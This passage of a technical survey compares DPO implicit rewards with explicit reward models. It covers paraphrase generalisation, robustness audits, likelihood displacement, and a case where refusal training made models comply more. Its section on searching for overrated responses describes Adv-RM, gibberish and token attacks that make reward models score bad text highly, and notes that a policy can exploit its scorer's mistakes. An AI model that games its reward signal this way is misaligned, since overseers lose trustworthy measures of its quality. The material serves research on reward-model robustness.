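A scorer that had learned nothing about the new phrases would be right about half the time, but this one was right only 2% of the time because it scored disagreement higher in almost every case. The choice of phrases may be partly responsible. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected responses in the training data, but none of the chosen ones. Training makes "My" a less likely first word, which lowers the score of any response that starts with it. This would still be the kind of failure that Razin and colleagues describe, because a first word should not outweigh the answer. There were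 only two paraphrases of each kind, so the 120 prompts are not 120 independent tests of wording. The experiment shows that the ranking can reverse almost completely, but not how often it would do so with other phrases.

### How training on one word affects its synonyms

Razin and colleagues explain these failures by deriving how a single training step changes the score of a response not used in that step. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. In an explicit reward model, that layer is a list of weights v that turns a representation into a score, while in a language model it is a table of weights that gives a probability for each token.

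Take a training pair with prompt x, chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, and an unseen prompt and response x′ and y′. One small step changes the explicit reward of the unseen response by

η·g·[ h(x′,y′)·h(x,y_w) − h(x′,y′)·h(x,y_l) ]

Here η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the scorer ranks the training pair badly. The products in the brackets measure how similar two hidden representations are. The unseen response's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its wording affects this change only through the representation, and language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

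The implicit reward's formula compares every token of the unseen response with every token of the two training responses. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s

Here p is the probability of the unseen response's token in the training token's position, and q is the probability of the training token in the unseen token's position. The last term, s, measures how much the model's predictions at the two positions overlap. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and the step works much as it does for an explicit model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when either word would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms generally would.

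Suppose, for example, that responses are one token long, and the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 40% each and "no" and "nope" 10% each. The training pair for this prompt has "yes" as the preferred response and "no" as the rejected one. One training step changes the implicit rewards by the following amounts, up to a common factor.

| Response | Effect of raising "yes" | Effect of lowering "no" | Total |
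|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.54 | +0.16 | +0.70 |
| certainly | −0.46 | +0.16 | −0.30 |
| no | −0.16 | −1.14 | −1.30 |
| nope | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.30 |

Training on "yes" has lowered the reward of "certainly", although the two words mean the same thing here. It has also lowered the reward of "nope" by exactly the same amount, so training has not changed how the scorer ranks "certainly" against "nope". An explicit reward model with sensible representations would have raised the reward of "certainly" and lowered that of "nope".

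This is no accident of the numbers. Write u_a for the final layer's weights for token a, and u_a⁰ for their values before training. The difference in implicit reward between two one-token responses a and b is

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = β·[ (u_a − u_b) − (u_a⁰ − u_b⁰) ]·h(x)

because everything else in the two log-probabilities cancels. A one-token training pair changes only the weights of its own two tokens. If neither a nor b ever appears as a training response, their weights never change, and the difference stays at zero however long training continues.

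Theorem 2 in the paper derives a result about accuracy from this. It assumes that the hidden representations are fixed, all training and test responses are single tokens, no test response appears as a response in training, both kinds of scorer can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, both scorers end up fitting the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. This is because it always gives both responses in a test pair the same score, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

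The theorem gives a stronger but conditional guarantee for the explicit model. It uses the smallest weights that score every chosen training response at least 1 point above its rejected partner. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that those weights rank correctly. If the representations of "certainly" and "yes" lie on the same side, the explicit model will rank the new pair correctly. The theorem gives no guarantee if the representations are badly organised.

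Real training violates the theorem's assumptions because responses are long, most of their tokens have occurred in training, and the hidden representations change too. The theorem is best read as a proof that the two scores can generalise completely differently from identical data, not as a prediction of 50% accuracy in practice. Razin and colleagues trained every parameter in all their experiments, so the results show that the mechanism also operates outside the simple case. To check the explanation for the explicit models' success in the agreement experiment, they computed the weights described above from the language models as they were before training. These weights ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of pairs for the others.

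They also tested other explanations for the implicit reward's weaker performance. One was that it is misled by depending on the representations at every position in a response, not just the final one, but an explicit model that averaged over all positions did about as well as the standard kind. They argue, with a proof and an experiment on a graph problem, that the implicit reward does not suffer from having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

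The most informative comparison is with a third kind of scorer, which prompts the language model to judge whether an answer to a question is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Like the implicit reward, this score is a token probability. Yet after training on the same chat pairs, it got 71.4% on new pairs and 66.6% on reworded ones, much closer to the explicit model than to the implicit reward. So the trouble comes from using the probabilities of the response's own words, not from using a language model's probabilities in general.

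### Ranking subtle errors

Tests of released models often give a different picture. RM-Bench is particularly relevant because it separates content from style. GPT-4o wrote almost all the better responses and, except on some safety prompts, the worse ones too, so a scorer can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For chat, Liu and colleagues made the worse response by adding factual errors to a copy of the better one. For maths and code, the worse response is another attempt that failed an automatic check. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

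Comparing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine results. The hard comparisons are those where the worse response has the fancier style. Even the leading explicit models averaged 46.6% on these, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and found that DPO models did better than their explicit counterparts. They suggest that DPO models have potential as reward models.

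This appears to contradict the matched comparisons, but sensitivity to wording may explain both. That sensitivity is a weakness when the words change and the meaning doesn't, but it could help when one changed word makes an answer wrong, as in the Schrödinger's cat example. The explicit model there gave the right and wrong versions nearly equal scores, presumably because their representations were nearly equal, whereas an implicit score includes a separate term for the word that differs. The results on code fit this explanation. Lambert and colleagues describe RewardBench's reasoning pairs as largely code in which the correct and faulty versions differ by only one or two tokens, and these code pairs are where the implicit reward beat the explicit one in both of Razin and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

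### Auditing released models for lost confidence

Accuracy changes only when the order of two responses changes. *Reward Auditor* can detect smaller shifts because it measures a scorer's confidence that the better response is better, defined as the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). It computes this confidence for each pair before and after changing the text in a way that should not affect the ranking. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses across pairs.

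The method uses a permutation test to judge whether a loss could be due to chance. If the change of text had no systematic effect, a gain and a loss of the same size would be equally likely for any pair. So the test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. A further correction accounts for testing ten kinds of change, since each test is another chance of a false alarm.

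Five of the changes affect the prompt: added emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the responses. The audit tested 26 released models on pairs from RM-Bench. The table gives the effect sizes of the response changes on chat, with asterisks marking statistically significant losses.

| Change to the responses | Tulu-2-DPO-13B (implicit) | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (implicit) | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (explicit) |
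|---|---|---|---|
| Made longer | 0.09 | 0.77* | −0.22 |
| Put into Markdown | 0.08 | 0.91* | −0.12 |
| Synonyms for key words | −0.05 | 0.27* | 0.35* |
| Translated | −0.08 | 0.46* | 0.50* |
| Translated, expanded and put into Markdown | 0.01 | 0.70* | −0.00 |

The two DPO-trained models have very different results. Tulu-2-DPO-13B is one of only four models in the audit with no significant loss on any of the ten changes. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has no significant loss when the prompt changes, but a significant one for every change to the responses. Its largest losses come with longer and more heavily formatted text, which would affect a score summed over tokens the most. But the Tulu model's score is also a sum over tokens, so the sum cannot be the whole explanation.

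In the *Reward Auditor* tests, 17 of the 21 conventional explicit reward models lost significant confidence when synonyms replaced key words. *Reward Auditor* suggests that such models may rely more on surface vocabulary than on meaning, which is very close to Razin and colleagues' conclusion about implicit rewards. The two findings are compatible, because Razin and colleagues' explicit models also lost accuracy on reworded chat. Explicit scores may still depend heavily on wording, even if less than implicit ones do.

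The Tulu model's clean record also needs careful reading, because the audit measures lost confidence, and a scorer that starts with little confidence can't lose much. A broken scorer that gave every response the same score would have 50% confidence before and after every change, so it would pass perfectly. The Tulu model is certainly not broken, but it ranked 58.3% of pairs correctly on RewardBench's hard chat section, compared with 68.6% for SOLAR, which restyling disturbs more.

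The coefficient β has no effect on ranking accuracy, but it can also affect this audit. Suppose a change of style reduces the log-ratio gap between the two responses from 5 to 2 on one pair, and from 1 to −2 on another. With β = 0.1, confidence falls by about 7 percentage points on both. With β = 1, it falls by 11 points on the first pair and 61 on the second. Changing β therefore changes the average and spread of the losses, and can change the effect size, even with the same policy and responses. As a result, effect sizes for two DPO models trained with different values of β are not strictly comparable.

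### Why the comparisons disagree

In their matched experiments, Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues held the data and the starting model fixed, so the differences they found can mostly be attributed to how the score is computed. But their models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their training runs were short. A leaderboard compares released models that people use, but those models differ in data, size and base model as well as in the kind of score, and the other differences can affect the results more.

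RewardBench includes enough related models to show roughly how much model size and the base model affect scores. The overall score of the Tulu 2 DPO models rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion. The base model matters at least as much. Among models with similar DPO training on UltraFeedback, one built on Gemma scored 66.4 and one built on Mistral scored 71.8. ArmoRM, the explicit model at the top of the table, is built on Llama 3, while the Tulu 2 models are built on the older Llama 2, so its lead over them cannot be attributed to its explicit score alone.

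Small choices about data can matter even more. Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta are DPO models that differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback. The alpha version's data had refusals removed, and Lambert and colleagues link this to its higher safety score, 74.3% against 61.0% for beta. The 13-point gap between these two implicit rewards is more than four times the average gap that Lin and colleagues found between implicit and explicit scores.

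## Searching for responses the implicit reward overrates

A scorer can correctly rank the pairs chosen for a benchmark and still give very high scores to terrible responses outside it. An attacker can find such responses by running a search guided by the scorer's own output. Researchers have done this to explicit reward models with great success. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a DPO-trained scorer, so most of what we can say about the implicit reward comes from its formula and from related uses of log-ratios.

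### How attacks on explicit reward models work

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad responses that get high scores. The difficulty is recognising a bad response without asking a person every time. Their method, Adv-RM, uses an auxiliary reward model for this. Let R₁ be the target's score, R₂ the auxiliary model's score, and T the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. When R₁ is above T, the attacking model earns

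R₁ − λ·R₂

and when it isn't, the attacking model earns much less. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most by finding responses that the auxiliary model scores very low, as long as the target still scores them above average.

An attack succeeds if the target scores the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a gold judge prefers the ordinary one. In a synthetic test with a larger reward model as the gold judge, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 prompts. Training a policy against the target for three times the usual number of steps succeeded on only 8%, mostly because the policy's responses were still good. The table gives success rates against released reward models, with people as the judges.

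| Target | Adv-RM | Prolonged ordinary training | Replacing words with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. The success rate against the 70B model fell from 83% to 24% when the language model Llama 405B replaced the human judges. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges as well.

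They then added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data as rejected examples and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train against the new reward model for two to three times as long before getting worse. Despite this large gain in robustness, its score on RewardBench, which measures ordinary ranking accuracy, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. A reward model that resists Adv-RM may still be exploitable, because the method can miss responses that both reward models overrate.

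Adv-RM's attacker writes mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its attacker writes a response, a fixed table swaps each token for another, and the target scores the garbled result. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker on that score alone, with no KL penalty. In one version, the table is a random permutation of the vocabulary. In another, the target's tokenizer decodes the attacker's token IDs into different text.

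Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They wrote eight attack responses for each of 100 prompts and compared each response with GPT-5's answer.

| Responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Attack using another tokenizer | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Attack using a random permutation | 43.8 | 100% |

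On a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a string of repeated programming terms and multilingual fragments scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Both versions of the attack also outscored GPT-5 more than 90% of the time on a reward model built on Qwen. Random tokens scored badly, so the search has to find particular sequences. Some of these work only at full length. In the tokenizer version, cutting responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 reduced the average score from above 30 to about 7.

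Some scorers resist this kind of search. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. Adding 100 optimised tokens to flawed maths solutions raised one small model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 0.66 to 0.44. That model scores a solution by its worst step, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowered others. Maths also makes it easier to confirm that a response is bad. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) measures whether a solution's score rises after a verified change in its correctness.

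### What the same search would find in a log-ratio

Since π(y|x) is at most 1, the implicit reward cannot exceed β·log[1/π_ref(y|x)]. This bound depends on the response and grows without limit as π_ref(y|x) approaches zero. An attacker looking for extreme scores will therefore end up among responses to which the reference model assigns almost no probability.

An attacker can easily build such responses one token at a time. Each model's next-token probabilities sum to one, so unless the two models agree exactly, at least one token must be more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Always picking the token with the highest ratio of policy probability to reference probability raises the implicit reward at every step where the models differ, although the token that ends the response may lower it again. An explicit reward model does not provide a score that adds up token by token.

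The token with the highest ratio can be absurd. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) described this problem before DPO existed. Its method generates text by maximising the log-probability under a large model minus that under a small one. In one context where "1961" was a good continuation, the highest-scoring token was "NetMessage". Its probability was 3×10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8×10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, which gives a log-ratio above 10. The ratio can also underrate correct tokens. After the first part of "unicorn", both models gave the second part a probability of about 99%, so it scored almost zero.

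Their two models differ in size, whereas a DPO policy and its reference model differ in training, but the arithmetic is the same. With β = 0.1, a token with a ratio like that of "NetMessage" would add about 1 to the implicit reward.

Responses with high implicit rewards are always rare under the reference model, but they may be rare or common under the policy. The average of π/π_ref over the reference model's responses is at most 1, so at most a fraction e^(−c/β) of them can have an implicit reward of c or more. With β = 0.1, fewer than 1 in 22,000 can reach a reward of 1.

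Adv-RM's objective also changes when it uses implicit rewards. Suppose the auxiliary scorer is another DPO policy π₂, with the same reference model and the same β as the target π₁. Leaving aside Adv-RM's rescaling of scores, the attacker's objective becomes

R₁ − λ·R₂ = β·[ log π₁ − λ·log π₂ + (λ − 1)·log π_ref ]

At λ = 1 the reference model cancels, and the attacker looks for text on which the two policies differ, however unlikely that text is. At λ = 10 the attacker gains most from text that training has made less likely under π₂ but not under π₁. This is a sensible target, but the objective is also unbounded above, because the probability under π₂ can be arbitrarily small.

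### Limiting which responses count

What a successful attack shows depends on which responses the attacker may use.

| Allowed responses | Limit on the implicit reward | What an overrated bad response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | None | The scorer is wrong about this string, which the policy may never write |
| Responses with a probability of at least ε under the reference model | β·log(1/ε) | The scorer is wrong about text that the starting model could plausibly write |
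| Responses sampled from the policy | No fixed limit, but the average is β·KL(π‖π_ref) | The scorer is wrong about text that the policy does write |

An unrestricted search should almost always succeed. Suppose a string of 2,048 nonsense tokens has an average log-probability of −15 per token under the reference model, or −30,720 in total. If the policy's total is 1% closer to zero, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 is about 31. Preference training does little to keep the ratio of policy to reference probability near 1 on such strings. The policy would still never write the string, so finding it reveals very little about the policy's behaviour.

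Finding an overrated response is more informative if the search is restricted to responses that the reference model finds plausible, meaning that it gives them a probability of at least ε. If such a response has a positive implicit reward, the policy must also give it a probability above ε. Choosing ε is difficult because every long response is improbable as a whole. Even a sensible response of 200 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ if each token has a 50% chance.

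Methods that search during generation usually filter individual tokens instead. Li and colleagues allow only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the large model's top choice, and *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) uses a similar filter. The large model corresponds to the policy here, so this filter would still allow a token with almost no probability under the reference model if the policy gives it a high probability. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for improving how closely models follow their instructions, considers only the base model's most likely tokens, which is closer to filtering by the reference model.

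Filtering out unlikely tokens does not guarantee a plausible response. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance, the response has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A tester can avoid this by sampling complete responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest implicit reward, but this search is unlikely to find large rewards. With 64 samples and β = 0.1, the chance of finding a response with a reward of 1 or more is below 0.3%.

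Another option is to penalise implausible text instead of banning it. Adding β·log π_ref to the implicit reward leaves β·log π, which can't exceed zero. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues used this to show that the response with the highest penalised reward is the policy's most likely response. A search that kept the five best partial responses at each step raised win rates by 10–15% over one that kept a single candidate. They warn that deeper search could lead to reward hacking. This is the closest published work to a search attack on a DPO-trained scorer, but it was meant to improve responses, and its score no longer included the reference model. Li and colleagues note that searching for the most likely text often produces short, repetitive writing.

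Sampling from the policy gives the strongest evidence about behaviour, since the policy itself produces every response found this way. A plainly bad sample with a positive implicit reward is a degenerate generation. But checking only samples with high implicit rewards would miss bad responses that were already common before preference training. If training lowers the probability of a bad response from 30% to 25%, its implicit reward is slightly negative, but users still see it a quarter of the time.

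### When the implicit reward scores other models' responses

An unrestricted exploit matters much more when people use the implicit reward to score text from another source, because another model may write a string that the policy is unlikely to write.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, reused the log-ratio in this way to choose between maths solutions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on whole solutions labelled correct or incorrect, then scored each step by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. Nobody had to label the steps. They justify this by proving that the total up to any point equals

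β·log( average of exp(r̂(x,y)/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the solution )

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the finished solution. A partial solution thus scores well if its possible continuations do, with extra weight on the best ones.

In the tests, three language models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the scorer selected the one whose worst step it scored highest. Each trained scorer also solved problems itself. The table compares four losses that use the log-ratio. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and cross-entropy can learn from individually labelled solutions, while the DPO and Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) scorers were trained on pairs.

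| Training | Accuracy when choosing between solutions | Accuracy when solving problems itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

The DPO model was the best at scoring responses and the worst at solving problems, while the KTO model was the opposite. This is strong evidence against inferring a policy's quality from how well its implicit reward ranks other models' responses. However, the training was meant to produce good scorers, so the drop in problem-solving may be larger than in ordinary DPO training.

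Choosing from more candidates is also a mild search for overrated responses. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions, going from 4 candidates to 64 lowered the accuracy of the KTO scorer's selections from 72.6% to 67.2%. The DPO scorer stayed at about 72%. This does not show that it would withstand a real attack, because a capable model wrote all the candidates to solve the problems, not to fool the scorer.

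Scoring a solution by its worst step also helps, since one token with a huge ratio cannot compensate for a bad step elsewhere. But the log-ratio can still score individual steps wrongly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a good step may lose reward because both models assign it a high probability, and a bad step may gain reward because both assign it a low one. Leaving out the reference model did not reduce accuracy in their tests, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

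*TreeBoN* (2024) uses the implicit reward of unfinished responses to guide a tree search. One variant divides the total reward by the number of tokens. Another gives each token's log-ratio 0.95 times the weight of the one before, so the weights never add up to more than 20, however long the response is. Both changes reduce the advantage of longer responses, but a single early token with an extreme ratio can still distort the score.

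Training another policy on these scores puts the most pressure on them. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PRIME. The scorer and the policy start as copies of the same model but then train separately, so the policy can exploit the scorer's mistakes just as it could with an explicit reward model. The researchers expected a fixed scorer to fail eventually, so they update the scorer on the policy's latest solutions, using an automatic check of the final answers. In their comparison, an updated scorer that began as a copy of the starting model did best, ahead of a fixed scorer that had received extra training.

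After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the answer check alone. But PRIME's policy was also rewarded by that check, so the result does not show that the implicit reward is safe to optimise on its own. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors, and that a policy can learn to exploit steps that are scored too highly. When Tiwari and colleagues trained policies using only the scores of explicit process reward models, the scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct.

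## Judging robustness by what the policy writes

People who use a language model read its responses and never see its log-ratios, which is the main reason to judge a directly aligned policy by its output. Suppose that a response y to a prompt x would do an amount of harm h(x,y) to whoever received it. The expected harm of answering the prompt is then

Σ_y π(y|x)·h(x,y)

The implicit reward does not appear in this sum. Misranking a pair of responses adds almost nothing to the total if the policy almost never writes either one.

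Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

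### Why both probabilities can fall

For each preference pair, direct alignment losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Dividing both responses' probabilities by ten lowers both rewards by β·log 10, so the difference and the loss stay the same. But a policy's probabilities must sum to one, so other responses have to become more likely, and the loss does not steer that probability towards good ones.

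An explicit reward model also learns only from differences. In RLHF, however, a policy that drifts towards an unseen response will sample it and get a score for it, though the score may be wrong. Direct alignment on a fixed dataset never samples from the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes this precise. Each preference pair becomes a vector with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one, and 0 for every other possible response. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix Q, and the loss depends on the policy only through

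Q·(log π − log π_ref)

If Q maps a change in the log-probabilities to zero, the change does not affect the loss. The proposition is that if such a change exists among the responses in the data, and every prompt has a response outside the data, then infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data.

Their example has one prompt, three responses, and two comparisons that contradict each other: y₁ beat y₂ once and y₂ beat y₁ once. Assume that the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, and let u be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The DPO loss is

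log(1 + e^(−u)) + log(1 + e^u)

which is smallest at u = 0, so any policy that also gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability minimises it. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) do this, and so do (0, 0, 1). (Strictly, the log-ratios are undefined when both probabilities are zero, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).) The policy could write y₃ almost every time, although nobody ever compared y₃ with anything.

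Any dataset meets the first condition, because lowering the log-probability of every response in the data by the same amount preserves the differences between them. Rafailov and colleagues describe this condition as the harder one to meet, and use contradictory labels to meet it. The contradictory labels matter because they give the DPO loss a minimum that a policy can reach. With consistent labels, the loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses widens, without ever reaching a minimum.

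In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that labels are consistent, that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its lowest value whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, as long as those of the chosen responses stay above zero. A policy could give each chosen response a probability of one in a billion, put nearly all the remaining probability on text outside the data, and still be optimal. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but does not rule it out.

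Although bad solutions exist, training may not reach them. Fisch and colleagues study where training leads in a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently of the others. They prove that DPO moves probability in this model towards responses that repeat one word, the one whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected response.

In an invented example, the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and in the only training pair, "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". Training raises the weight of "cat" by some amount τ and lowers the weight of "dog" by the same amount.

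| τ | "the cat sat" (chosen) | "the dog sat" (rejected) | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 90% |

The chosen response becomes slightly more likely at first, then its probability falls close to zero. Once training begins, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a growing margin, yet the policy ends up writing "cat cat cat" nine times out of ten. Unlike this policy, real language models take word order into account, so the example only illustrates how the failure can arise.

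Any one long response is so improbable that removing it entirely frees almost no probability for other responses. Making it less likely can still be dangerous because responses share parameters. A training step that makes one refusal less likely can do the same to thousands of similar refusals, which together may account for most of what the policy writes.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether probability shifts in this way outside language models. They built a small decision tree in which the policy, a recurrent neural network, picks one of three actions at each step. Each action is like a token, and a complete path is like a response. They fine-tuned the network on three paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of them.

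The tree is small enough to track the probability of every path. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the data, mostly to a few of them. DPO sometimes kept much of its probability on the preferred path, but results varied between runs, as expected when many solutions fit equally well. Using only one preference pair is deliberately extreme. The experiment shows that probability can move outside the data, but it can't show whether the outputs get worse, because the paths have no quality of their own.

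### When the opposite answer gains

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain probability in language models when the chosen responses lose it. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

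In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected responses were each one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
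|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | None |

The run in the last row has the largest fall in the probability of the chosen response, but the fall is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case. This run would look the most alarming of the four if we monitored only that probability, but reading the output immediately shows that the answer is the same.

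Razin and colleagues attribute the harmful cases to the geometry of the model's final layer. Each token has a list of weights, and its score is the dot product of those weights and the hidden representation of the text so far. Training on a pair pushes the representation in the direction of the chosen token's weights minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose weights point in that direction.

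As a simplified example, suppose each token has a single weight that measures agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation towards agreement, by (−1) − (−2) = +1. If the three words start at 30%, 65% and 5%, and the weights stay fixed, one full step changes them to about 77%, 23% and 1%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" is now the most likely of the three. In the explanation for the paraphrase experiments on the implicit reward, the representations stayed fixed and the final layer learned, whereas real training changes both.

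For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two responses in a pair look to the model. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations at every position in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the fall.

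Interference between training pairs is probably a second cause of displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on one pair made the preferred response and others with similar meaning more likely, and displacement appeared only when many pairs interfered with each other. This seems to conflict with the results of Razin and colleagues, but they chose words that were close in meaning and trained for longer, while the pairs in the 2025 paper contrasted a good answer with an explicitly worse one.

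### Training a model to refuse and getting the opposite

Similar pairs are common when developers try to make an already cautious model more cautious. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a small reward model chose between them. Over 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

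After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Each model's rate fell by a similar amount on held-out prompts. The only aim here was to make the models refuse, whereas preference training often trades safety against helpfulness.

This is the strongest evidence for judging policies by their output. The training loss was falling, so by that measure the policy was learning the preferences. A test of how the policy ranks two refusals could therefore have shown improvement while the policy was starting to comply.

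Razin and colleagues prevented the damage by removing similar pairs. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more, so this remedy discards most of the data.

These models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little about current systems from their refusal rates. But researchers still study the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push both probabilities towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue.

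### Keeping the chosen response likely

The obvious remedy is to penalise the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was. Pal and colleagues proposed this in their 2024 paper *Smaug*, under the name DPO-Positive. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, analyse its loss, which is

−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − k·max(0, −r̂(x,y_w)) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model.

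Cho and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy can still reduce the loss by pushing the rejected response down. In an example with β = 0.1 and k = 5, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%.

| Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | DPO-Positive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
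| 20% | 0.0001% | 0.29 | 0.39 |

In the second row, the penalty makes the loss higher than at the start when the chosen response's probability halves. In the third row, the rejected response's probability has fallen so far that the loss is lower than at the start despite the penalty, so DPO-Positive discourages displacement but does not prevent it.

Another remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. This stopped refusals from falling in Razin and colleagues' experiment, although filtering the data raised them further. Cho and colleagues point out that, with common settings, the added term acts on the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training can become mere imitation of the chosen responses.

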